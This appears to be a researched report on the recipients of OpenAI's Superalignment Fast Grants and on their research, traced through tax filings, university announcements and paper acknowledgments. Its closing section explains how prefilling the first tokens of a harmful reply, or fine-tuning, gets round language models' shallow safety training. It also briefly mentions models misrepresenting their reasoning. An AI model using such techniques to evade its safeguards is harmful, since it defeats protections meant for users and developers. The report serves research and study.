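# Who Received OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

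## What the grants offered and what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched the Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The $10 million programme funded researchers outside the company to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It focused on aligning systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI called superalignment. Two universities reported that 50 of 2,700 applications won funding, but no complete public list of the winners has turned up.

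OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, the team had four years to solve the core technical problems and was promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Leike wanted AI systems to do much of the research. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he expected machine learning in general to become good at designing and running experiments. He saw the team's own job as automating the harder part, deciding what to investigate. OpenAI also tried to recruit human researchers through the grants, and said in its launch announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, that it was particularly excited about drawing newcomers into the field.

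### The research OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's case for the programme began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies then used to align their chatbots. People rate a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which nobody could check well enough to know whether it was safe to run.

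The call for proposals listed three lines of research first. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. People would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman model. On the day the grants opened, OpenAI published a first experiment on the question, using a small model in place of the human. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal states represent and how they produce its output. OpenAI asked whether it could be used to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' output on tasks too hard to check unaided.

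The call then gave a looser list of topics, ending with "and more". Work on honesty concerns whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning a model writes out reflects what led to its answer. Anthropic, a rival developer, warns that models may systematically misrepresent how they reached an answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. "Evals and testbeds" covers tests of what models can and will do, and controlled settings for trying out alignment methods. Almost any alignment paper from 2024 or 2025 would have fitted the call, so a paper's subject is poor evidence that this programme paid for it.

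### Terms and timetable

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year Superalignment Fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. A student who needed more computing power could apply for an ordinary grant instead. Applicants did not need experience in alignment work. Grantable's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a copy of the conditions on a grant-listing site, lists a grant term of one to two years. OpenAI expected recipients to spend mainly on computing, salaries, students and data from human participants. It also expected to be able to fund people and institutions in most countries.

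Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to OpenAI's programme page, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks, by 17 March. Under its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, OpenAI would then tell the prospective winners that they had preliminary approval, complete its checks, sign a grant agreement and transfer the money, all within about a month. If OpenAI kept to this timetable, the first payments arrived by mid-April 2024. OpenAI could pay some multi-year grants annually, after a light review of progress. Universities could take no more than 10% of direct costs as overhead.

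The payment terms may make the list of recipients harder to reconstruct from university records. OpenAI expected universities to treat its money as a "gift", which usually involves less paperwork than a sponsored research contract. It also hoped to pay the fellows' computing money directly to the students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Payments made this way may leave no university record.

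### What recipients owed

Recipients had few obligations. In its FAQ, OpenAI asked them for a brief quarterly email on their progress and expected them to publish or otherwise publicly share their results at the end of the grant. Under the fine print, they were also to send OpenAI a final write-up, which would usually just be the paper or papers. Recipients were invited to a Slack workspace with other winners and OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI also planned to hold office hours.

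This arrangement produces papers but no public list of recipients. Grantees sent their quarterly emails to OpenAI, which did not publish them. They had to make their results public, but the reporting requirements do not oblige them to name the funder. Those who do thank OpenAI can choose their own wording, so some give the programme's full name and others mention only "OpenAI". A recipient whose project failed, or who changed subject halfway, might leave no public record of the grant.

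Searches by the programme's name found no OpenAI list of recipients, no report on results and no second round of grants. This doesn't prove that none exists, since OpenAI could have published a list under another title.

### The partial list in a tax return

A partial official list of recipients appears in a tax return. US charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit arm (now the OpenAI Foundation), must name in their annual return the domestic organisations to which they gave more than $5,000. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, signed on 17 November 2025, lists 22 grants, 14 of which have the stated purpose "Superalignment Research Grant". These 14 grants went to 13 institutions and total $4,927,000.

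| Institution | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 and $102,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
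| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

This is the strongest available evidence of who received the money, because it comes from the payer and under the programme's own name. OpenAI named the institutions but gave no researchers' names or project titles. The number of awards is also unclear. Michigan has two entries and every other institution has one, but a single entry, such as Berkeley's $950,000, could cover one large grant or several smaller ones. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received $150,000, exactly the value of a fellowship, so these may have been fellowships. But a small ordinary grant could also come to $150,000, and OpenAI had hoped to pay half of each fellowship directly to the student, which would have left $75,000 for the university. All the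 recipients are universities or graduate institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

The same return lists two other payments for AI safety under different descriptions: $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety and $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund". The return doesn't link either payment to the Fast Grants, so neither belongs on the list.

About half of the advertised $10 million does not appear in the 2024 return. This is partly because OpenAI's nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals in the United States, and none to foreign organisations or foreign individuals. Any independent researchers, students paid directly or universities outside the United States that received grants must therefore have got the money from another source, most likely one of OpenAI's companies, or in a different year. The return would also not include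 later instalments of multi-year grants. OpenAI may never have spent the full $10 million, but the return does not show whether it did.

### Where the money came from

OpenAI first planned to spend part of the money on prizes. In a talk days before the launch, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns of the Superalignment team promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the team's forthcoming paper. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved their money into the Fast Grants, according to a note now above the talk's transcript. The two sums come to a little over $9 million, short of the $10 million announced at launch, so either the prize fund was closer to $3 million or someone added money before the launch.

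Schmidt's share of the funding is less clear. The announcement has only the words "in partnership with Eric Schmidt". Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, thanked Schmidt for the support in a launch-day post, *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), but named no amount. The only explicit figure is in a comment under Yadav's notice of the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote, without citing a source, that at least half the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, and that OpenAI publicised and administered the programme.

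The nonprofit's accounts fit that claim rather well. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the organisation's tax filings, shows contributions of $1,611 in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023, the year of the launch, and $4,433 in 2024. The nonprofit paid out $4.9 million in Superalignment grants in 2024. The simplest reading is that Schmidt gave roughly half of the $10 million to the nonprofit, which passed it on to American institutions, and that OpenAI's commercial side covered the rest.

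This remains a guess based on two similar totals. The public filings do not identify the donor, and the nonprofit already had enough assets to pay the grants without a gift. One entry in the 2024 return is also evidence against a direct gift from Schmidt. Charities of this type must report how much of their support over five years came from large private donors, counting only the part of each donor's gifts above 2% of total support, a threshold of about $177,000 here. OpenAI entered zero. If that is correct, the $5 million cannot have come directly from Schmidt or from a private foundation. It could have come through a publicly supported charity, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, which wealthy donors often use. The entry could also be a mistake. A Schmidt contribution of about $5 million still looks likely, but no primary source confirms it.

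### After the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left. The programme's timetable put the first payments about a month earlier, so the dissolution probably did not stop them. It could have affected later stages of the programme, which required someone at OpenAI to read the quarterly emails, host the office hours and review progress before each annual payout. It is not publicly known who took over this work.

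The fellowship, too, seems to have ended after its first year. OpenAI had described it as lasting one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue if it went well, but there is no sign of a second group of fellows. Grantable still lists the programme as open for applications, but the listing is out of date. In 2026 OpenAI started a separate safety fellowship without the Superalignment name.

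OpenAI announced its next large contribution to outside alignment research on 19 February 2026, when it said it would give $7.5 million to The Alignment Project (Business Today, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had created this global research fund the year before. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. The institute announced the fund's first 60 grantees and put total support at £27 million. The fund's backers also include Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations.

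The difference in disclosure probably has more to do with who ran each programme than with any change in OpenAI's attitude. A government institute that pools money from many donors has to account for it to all of them. OpenAI itself collected the Fast Grants applications, chose the winners and received the reports. The only list of recipients it is known to have made public is the one US tax law required.

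## Recipients named in university and personal announcements

OpenAI's tax return lists institutions but no people. Universities and recipients have since published some of the names in press releases, profiles and CVs. These confirm three awards, held by four people, at three of the institutions on the return. Xiangyu Qi is probably a fifth recipient.

| Recipient | Institution | Date | Announced sum | OpenAI's 2024 payments to the institution |
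|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng | University of Virginia | Announced September 2024 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora (joint) | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC); Princeton | Awarded April 2024 | None given | $230,000 to TTIC; $420,000 to Princeton |
| Ashwinee Panda | Princeton | Awarded 2024 | $200,000 | $420,000, as above |
| Xiangyu Qi (probable) | Princeton | None given | None given | $420,000, as above |

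### Yu Meng

Meng's award is the best documented. The University of Virginia's engineering school announced it on 18 September 2024 in a press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), which gives the programme's name, the sum and an outline of the project. The sum exactly matches OpenAI's 2024 payment to the university, so this was probably the university's only award from OpenAI's nonprofit that year, and OpenAI probably paid it all at once.

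Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, planned to study how to train AI systems on imperfect and changing data. For part of the project, Meng would test techniques for helping a model pick out the important information in data that is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled. This is close to weak-to-strong generalization, because a weak supervisor's labels also contain many mistakes. The kind of mistake matters, though, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a supervisor who always misjudges the same sort of case may teach the model to misjudge it too. It is unclear from the public outline which kind Meng meant to study.

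The project would also look at how training should change as human knowledge grows, and compare training data made by people with data made by AI. It included this comparison because advanced models might one day guide other models about as well as people can, which would let developers train models on tasks with few good human labels.

Much of this work could make AI systems more capable as well as safer. Meng spoke of going "beyond advancing AI capabilities" to keep systems aligned with human values, and the university expected the project to make models both more accurate and less biased. The grant's title alone does not show how the project would divide its effort between capability and safety.

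### Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora

TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile of Li, dates the joint award to April 2024. Li had joined TTIC as an assistant professor the previous autumn. He earned his doctorate at Princeton, where Arora is a professor.

Li and Arora wanted to develop a theory explaining weak-to-strong generalization and to design new algorithms that would strengthen the effect. In OpenAI's first experiments, a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4 on language tasks, and GPT-4 typically performed better than its supervisor. But as Li noted, OpenAI also found that naive fine-tuning, or simply training the strong model further on the weak model's labels, was not enough.

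The effect needs explaining because a large model can often learn to reproduce the labels it is given, including the errors. Many different solutions may fit the same labels about equally well, and which one the model learns depends partly on the training method and partly on what the model learned before. Li already worked on closely related questions, including the implicit bias of optimization algorithms (their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) and why models with more adjustable parameters than training examples can still do well on new data. With a good theory, researchers might be able to predict when weak supervision will work. This would be valuable for superhuman models, on which nobody could yet run the experiment.

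TTIC describes Li's field as the theory of deep learning and mentions no earlier work on alignment. He may therefore be one of the newcomers OpenAI hoped to attract.

TTIC did not disclose the size of Li's award. OpenAI's nonprofit paid the institute $230,000 in 2024, and this was probably the amount of his award, since he is the only known recipient there. Arora's award is harder to work out because Princeton had at least one other recipient.

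### Ashwinee Panda and Xiangyu Qi

That other recipient, Panda, was a doctoral student. Panda's *CV* (2026) lists a 2024 Superalignment Fast Grant of $200,000 for "Shallow Alignment", with Panda as principal investigator (project lead). The entry links to a post on the social network X, and the post's number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 10 April 2024. That agrees with TTIC's date for the award to Li and Arora, and roughly with OpenAI's promise to answer applicants by mid-March.

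On a personal homepage, *Ashwinee Panda*, Panda connects the grant with a paper arguing that the safety training of language models is shallow. Users can easily undo this training, for example by fine-tuning the model or writing the first words of its answer. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Panda wrote both the homepage and this version of the CV after the award, so they are evidence of what Panda credits to the grant in hindsight, which may differ from what the application proposed.

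It is also unclear whether OpenAI paid Princeton or paid Panda directly. Panda finished at Princeton and moved to the University of Maryland in 2024. If Princeton received the full $200,000 that year and had no recipients besides Panda and Arora, that leaves $220,000 for Arora, close to the $230,000 that went to TTIC. The joint award would then have been about $450,000, split almost evenly. This is a guess, since Princeton may have had other recipients.

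Qi could be that recipient. His profile on the website of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists "an OpenAI Superalignment Grant" among his sources of support, but gives no sum, date or project. Qi was then a doctoral student too, and he is the first author of the paper that Panda connects with the grant. He and Panda may well have shared one award, so it would be a mistake to count Qi's as a fourth.

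### Fellows, nonprofits and a weaker lead

Limited searches found no named holder of the Superalignment Fellowship and no nonprofit's own announcement of a grant. They could easily have missed a line in a student's CV or on a nonprofit's funding page. The only evidence for EleutherAI's $250,000 grant is the tax return.

A student recipient was not necessarily a fellow, because students could also apply for Fast Grants. Panda's $200,000 was more than the $150,000 fellowship, and the CV calls it a Fast Grant. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, part of its guidance for applicants, OpenAI offered to work with fellows on their individual circumstances, so some may have received their funding in a non-standard form.

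Surbhi Goel, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, may have received a grant, but the evidence is too vague to count her as a recipient. Her Schmidt Sciences profile lists OpenAI as one of four funders of her group but does not identify the programme. OpenAI's nonprofit paid the university $150,000 for Superalignment research in 2024, which could have been for Goel's group. It could equally have been for a fellowship for a student elsewhere in the university, and Goel's money from OpenAI could have come from a different programme.

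### How large the awards were

TTIC and the University of Virginia reported that 50 of 2,700 applications received awards, a success rate of about 1.9%. Even if every applicant had asked for only the $100,000 minimum, the requests would have totaled $270 million, 27 times the money available.

Neither institution gives a source for these figures. Both probably got them from OpenAI, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The institutions also differ slightly in what they count, since TTIC refers to applicants and Virginia to proposals. If Li and Arora's joint award counts once, the programme may have had more than 50 recipients.

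If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on those 50 awards, the mean award was $200,000. Meng's and Panda's awards were each that size. Two awards are too few to establish what was typical, but they suggest that OpenAI made a good number of grants near the bottom of its advertised range.

At most two grants could have reached $2 million, the top of the range, because three would have left only $4 million for the other 47 recipients, less than the $100,000 minimum for each. One grant of that size would have left an average of about $163,000 for the other 49, and two would have left an average of $125,000 for the other 48. The return shows that OpenAI's nonprofit paid no institution more than $950,000 in 2024, so any $2 million award went to a recipient not listed there or was paid in instalments.

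Neither university specifies whether the 50 include fellowships, so the average size of an ordinary grant is uncertain. Suppose OpenAI awarded ten fellowships, at a cost of $1.5 million. The ordinary grants would then have averaged $212,500 if the fellowships were among the 50, leaving 40 ordinary grants, or $170,000 if the fellowships were additional.

All these averages assume that OpenAI paid out the $10 million it advertised, but the actual total is unknown. If OpenAI made 50 awards, as the selection figures indicate, and kept to its $100,000 minimum, the awards total at least $5 million. That is slightly more than the $4,927,000 in the 2024 tax return, so the return cannot include the full amount of every award.

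At the mean of $200,000 each, $4,927,000 would pay for about 25 grants, but the return has only 14 entries, so some entries probably combine several grants. The $950,000 payments to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley could each cover four or five.

### What the announcements leave out

The announcements name recipients for three of the 50 awards, which is a small sample. The tax return lists 13 institutions, one of them twice. The three institutions with a named recipient received $850,000 in 2024, about 17% of the Superalignment money in the return. No announcement naming a recipient has turned up for the other ten, which include Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

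The sample is probably also skewed, because universities choose which grants to publicise. Both university announcements are about assistant professors. A grant from the maker of ChatGPT is good publicity for a junior academic, while a large laboratory with many funders might not issue a press release for $200,000. Panda's award is known from Panda's own CV and homepage. The sample omits researchers whose universities announced nothing and who don't list their grants on a CV or homepage.

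Announcements are also poor evidence of what recipients did with the money. When Virginia issued its press release, about six months after OpenAI's promised decision date, Meng was still due to begin the project "soon". UVA Engineering mentioned the grant again in 2025, when Forbes named Meng to its 30 Under 30 Asia list, but reported no results from it. TTIC described Li's research as under way but reported no findings. Researchers often change direction after winning a grant, and OpenAI's light reporting rules left recipients free to do so.

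## Recipients found in the acknowledgments of papers

Five papers from 2024 credit OpenAI's Superalignment programme in their acknowledgments. These acknowledgments confirm Xiangyu Qi as a recipient and name the first known Superalignment Fellow. They also point to as many as four awards missing from the university and personal announcements, probably at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and Stanford. OpenAI's tax return lists payments to all four universities.

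### Tracing an award

The wording of the credit to the programme differs in each of the five papers, so no single full phrase finds them all. The shorter phrases "Superalignment Fast Grant" and "OpenAI Superalignment" would together match all five, provided the search engine indexes acknowledgments as well as titles and abstracts. Searches on the wording found only *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of technical problems whose solution would help with overseeing AI. The other four were found by checking papers by likely recipients.

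The strength of the evidence depends on the wording of the acknowledgment. "Superalignment Fast Grant" and "Superalignment Fellowship" are the programme's own terms and confirm the source of the money. In the governance survey, one author acknowledges "an OpenAI Superalignment grant", so that author is only a probable recipient. The doubt is small, since OpenAI is not known to have run any other grant programme under the Superalignment name.

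Some acknowledgments make it harder to tell who received the money. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which tests whether models trained on easy problems can solve harder ones, credits the programme with supporting the work but does not name the grant holder. Other papers give only initials. The governance survey lists the recipient as "RS", which matches only one author, Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford. The authors seem to have avoided ambiguous initials, because they wrote "LHa" for Lewis Hammond, who shares the initials LH with another author, Lennart Heim. RS also thanks Stanford Data Science, which fits Schaeffer's affiliation.

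The last step is to merge records of the same award. This is easier for US National Science Foundation grants, which have numbers that authors can quote, as they do in three of the five papers. None of the five gives a number for OpenAI's money, possibly because OpenAI generally treated its payments to universities as gifts. Names and grammar are therefore the main clues to whether two records describe the same award.

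A June 2024 Princeton paper on the shallowness of safety training says that Qi and Ashwinee Panda are supported by "a Superalignment Fast Grant", in the singular. Panda's CV, Qi's Princeton profile and this paper therefore almost certainly describe the same $200,000 award. This also makes it a little more likely that the rest of OpenAI's 2024 payment to Princeton went to Sanjeev Arora.

Counting two papers that credit the same researcher's grant as one award could also be a mistake, because OpenAI allowed one person to take part in several applications for different projects.

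| Person | Institution | Wording | Paper | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda | Princeton | "a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI" | Paper on shallow safety training, June 2024 | Confirmed |
| Jiahai Feng | Berkeley | "the OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship" | Paper on propositional probes, June 2024 | Confirmed |
| Kenneth Li | Harvard | "Superalignment Fast Grants from OpenAI" | Paper on a chatbot dashboard, June 2024 | Confirmed, but may not be the grant holder |
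| Holder not named | Probably Carnegie Mellon | "OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants" | *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, March 2024 | Confirmed for the team only |
| Rylan Schaeffer | Stanford | "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, July 2024 | Probable |

### Students, supervisors and unnamed holders

Feng's entry is the clearest of the new ones. The paper is about propositional probes, which read simple facts, such as who lives where, from a language model's internal state. Its acknowledgment credits the fellowship to "JF" and lists separate funding for Feng's co-author Jacob Steinhardt. OpenAI awarded the fellowships to individual graduate students, so Feng was almost certainly the holder rather than someone paid from a supervisor's grant. The fellowship could account for only a small part of the $950,000 that OpenAI's nonprofit paid Berkeley in 2024.

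The Harvard paper describes a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them, including their age and gender. Its acknowledgment links the OpenAI money to "KL", who is Kenneth Li, then a doctoral student. The senior authors, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had seemed the probable grant holders, but Viégas is listed with a fellowship from Harvard's Radcliffe Institute instead, and Wattenberg has no individual funding listed. On this evidence, neither of them belongs on the list of recipients.

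It is unclear what kind of OpenAI support Li had. According to the acknowledgment, he is supported by "a fellowship from" a Harvard institute "and Superalignment Fast Grants from OpenAI". This most naturally means that he had a Harvard fellowship and a share of an OpenAI grant, but it could also mean that both organisations gave him fellowships. Even on the first reading, the grant could have been Li's own, because OpenAI let students apply for ordinary grants, or it could have belonged to a supervisor who used it to pay him. OpenAI's nonprofit paid Harvard $518,000 in 2024, more than three full fellowships would have cost, so it is quite possible that a professor, perhaps Viégas or Wattenberg, held a larger grant.

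*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* credits OpenAI and a Microsoft research programme with funding the work as a whole, and thanks Google for the doctoral fellowship of its first author, Zhiqing Sun. Sun was the likely candidate at Carnegie Mellon, but the acknowledgment doesn't name him as a recipient of the OpenAI grant, although he may have worked on the funded project. The grant holder was probably at Carnegie Mellon, since the university is on the tax return and several of the paper's authors worked there, but the team also had members elsewhere.

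Some evidence suggests that Schaeffer had his own award. His supervisor, Sanmi Koyejo, is also an author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and lists support from four funders, none of them OpenAI. If Koyejo had held the grant and paid Schaeffer from it, one might expect OpenAI to appear in both entries. This evidence is weak, since authors do not always list every grant. The size of Schaeffer's award is unknown, and "grant" might be a loose description of a fellowship.

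### False matches

Searches for OpenAI and alignment also turn up papers unrelated to the programme. "Superalignment" has become a general name for the research problem, so it appears in work with other funding. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), for example, credits the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and its economics ministry, but does not mention a grant from OpenAI.

The word "superalignment" in an acknowledgment does not prove that a paper received a grant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers thank Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, former leaders at the company, for "their vision of superalignment".

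Other papers thank OpenAI for credits, which is not evidence of a Superalignment grant. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges API credits, which pay for use of the company's models. Its research funding came from other sources, including the Flemish government, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use AI models, similarly acknowledges "OpenAI Research Credits".

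A newer programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, will make this kind of mistake easier. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April 2026, and it runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include robustness and the oversight of AI agents, so its fellows may write papers similar to those of the Superalignment grantees. If the acknowledgments of a paper from late 2026 or 2027 thank OpenAI for "a fellowship", the newer programme is the more likely source, but the funding could still be a Superalignment grant, because papers can appear long after a grant ends.

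### Funding a person and funding a paper

An acknowledgment can show that OpenAI supported a researcher without showing that it paid for the paper. In four of the five papers, the authors write that OpenAI's money supported particular people. The Princeton authors credit two computing clusters, one at Princeton and one at the Center for AI Safety, with supporting "this work", and in a neighbouring sentence credit OpenAI with supporting Qi and Panda. The Harvard authors likewise name three other organisations as sources of additional support for the dashboard project.

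Researchers on a grant often acknowledge it in whatever they write during its term, including side projects. The clearest example is Schaeffer's acknowledgment in the governance survey, which lists funding for nine authors individually and mentions OpenAI only for him. OpenAI's call for proposals did not name governance as a subject, although its open-ended list left room for some overlap. Schaeffer most likely contributed to the survey while OpenAI was paying for other work.

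Panda's CV and homepage also connect the grant with the Princeton paper's subject, which makes the link firmer than an acknowledgment alone would. There is no comparable evidence for Feng, Kenneth Li or Schaeffer, so it is unclear whether their papers are the projects OpenAI chose to fund.

Of the five papers, only *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* credits OpenAI with supporting the work itself. It first appeared in March 2024, about a month before the first grant payments were due, so the grant cannot have paid for the experiments in that version unless the team received its money unusually early. The grant could have paid for later revisions, and the team may have added the acknowledgment then.

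The other four papers also appeared soon after that date, three in June 2024 and the governance survey in July. Researchers can finish a paper in two or three months, but some of these projects had probably begun before the money arrived. In those cases, the grant might have helped by paying a student's salary for the last few months of work, but it would not have caused the research to happen.

### Why the list is incomplete

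The dates also suggest that the searches missed many papers. All five papers found are from the first half of 2024 or just after it, but the grants lasted one to two years, so much of the funded work should have appeared in 2025 and 2026. It is much less likely that the recipients stopped publishing.

Some omissions are unavoidable, because authors need not name the programme and may add an acknowledgment only to a later version of a paper. The searches could also have missed a student at a smaller department who thanked the programme in full, because checking the papers of likely recipients favours well-known groups at large universities.

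A better search would cover the acknowledgments of every paper on each topic OpenAI named. It could begin with the six institutions in the tax return that still have no identified recipient: Michigan, Texas at Austin, Cornell, Pennsylvania, Washington University in St. Louis and EleutherAI. OpenAI's nonprofit paid these six a total of $1,135,000 in 2024.

Other sources show that Yu Meng, Zhiyuan Li and Arora received grants, so their papers would be a useful test of this method. A thorough search of acknowledgments should find many of the remaining recipients if these three regularly credit the programme, but would miss many if they seldom do.

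## What the funded researchers found

Researchers funded by Superalignment Fast Grants developed a theory of weak-to-strong generalization, found a weakness in how developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and built a dashboard showing what a chatbot has inferred about its user. The theory is the result most clearly due to the programme. The other two projects probably began before OpenAI paid out any money.

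### Weak-to-strong generalization

The theory starts from an experiment that OpenAI's own researchers ran without grant money and described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the "student", on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, the "strong ceiling". They did this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer.

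Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the strong ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the measure is 0.5. The measure is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor, and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

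With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions, which would mean a score of 84% in the example above. But no method worked in every setting, and simple training on weak labels did particularly badly at reward modelling, the setting closest to how companies align chatbots. OpenAI's researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

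The test may also have been too easy. GPT-4 was trained on text written by people, which included human-level performance on tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model's training data may contain no examples of superhuman performance. Future models will probably also be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and might learn to copy their supervisors. GPT-4 had much less reason to learn to predict a small model's mistakes.

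OpenAI hoped that a strong model already knows how to do the task and needs weak labels only to bring that knowledge out. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025), Zhiyuan Li, Sanjeev Arora and four co-authors showed that a strong model can outperform its weak teacher without any such knowledge. They studied simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second learns. The student has a much wider first layer than the teacher, which means it has more units. The teacher learns from correct answers as well as its small size allows, while the student starts from nothing and learns only from the teacher.

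Their main theorem concerns the student's error, the average squared distance between its answers and the truth. If training stops at the right time, this error falls to about the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49 for networks with ReLU units, a standard type, and to about the teacher's error squared for linear networks. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.001 in the ReLU case or 0.0001 in the linear case, ignoring constant factors. If the student would have made almost no errors when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered would be about 0.9 in the ReLU case and 0.99 in the linear case.

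Training must stop early for the student to outperform its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed the same set-up with an infinitely wide student. The teacher's output is a sum of patterns, and after training for time t the student has reproduced a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each one, where ψ is larger for patterns that the network learns more easily. At t = 3, the student has learned 95% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth lies mostly in patterns with large ψ and the teacher's mistakes mostly in those with small ψ, the student has by then learned most of the truth and few of the mistakes. With unlimited training, it would copy the mistakes too and end up no better than the teacher.

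Medvedev and colleagues also proved that in this model the student's error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's could be up to about 100 times smaller, but if the teacher's error is 0.5, the student could only about halve it. The student can therefore improve least on the worst teachers, which is discouraging if people turn out to be very poor judges of superhuman systems.

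It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The theorems do not cover a student that is already pretrained, as GPT-4 was in OpenAI's experiment. They show that an advantage in size can be enough for weak-to-strong generalization, but not how much of GPT-4's improvement came from size and how much from pretraining. They also assume that the teacher's only flaw is being too small. A person with a consistent misconception might make mistakes that a student learns quickly, and then stopping training early would not help.

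Later work has strengthened the theory and found more limits. Oliveira and Paquette raised the ReLU exponent from 1.49 to 2, the best possible, for targets of a single level of complexity. They assume that the random units behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. For targets that mix simple and complex parts, the improvement can be smaller, because the parts need different stopping times. The right stopping time also depends on the target's complexity, which someone supervising a superhuman model might not know. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) extended the analysis to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

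The University of Virginia's announcements name no paper from Yu Meng's related project.

### Why safety training is easy to undo

The Princeton group's finding has more immediate practical use. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

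The researchers tested Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging the replies. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Adding a few words of refusal to the start of each reply made a model without safety training look almost as safe as a trained one. When the base version of Llama, which had no safety training, was made to begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

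They also compared the probabilities that the trained and untrained versions gave to each token of a harmful reply. These differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, so little stops a trained model once something gets it past the opening refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the safety-trained Llama produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

The likely cause is that ordinary safety training never teaches a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them by complying, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to correct.

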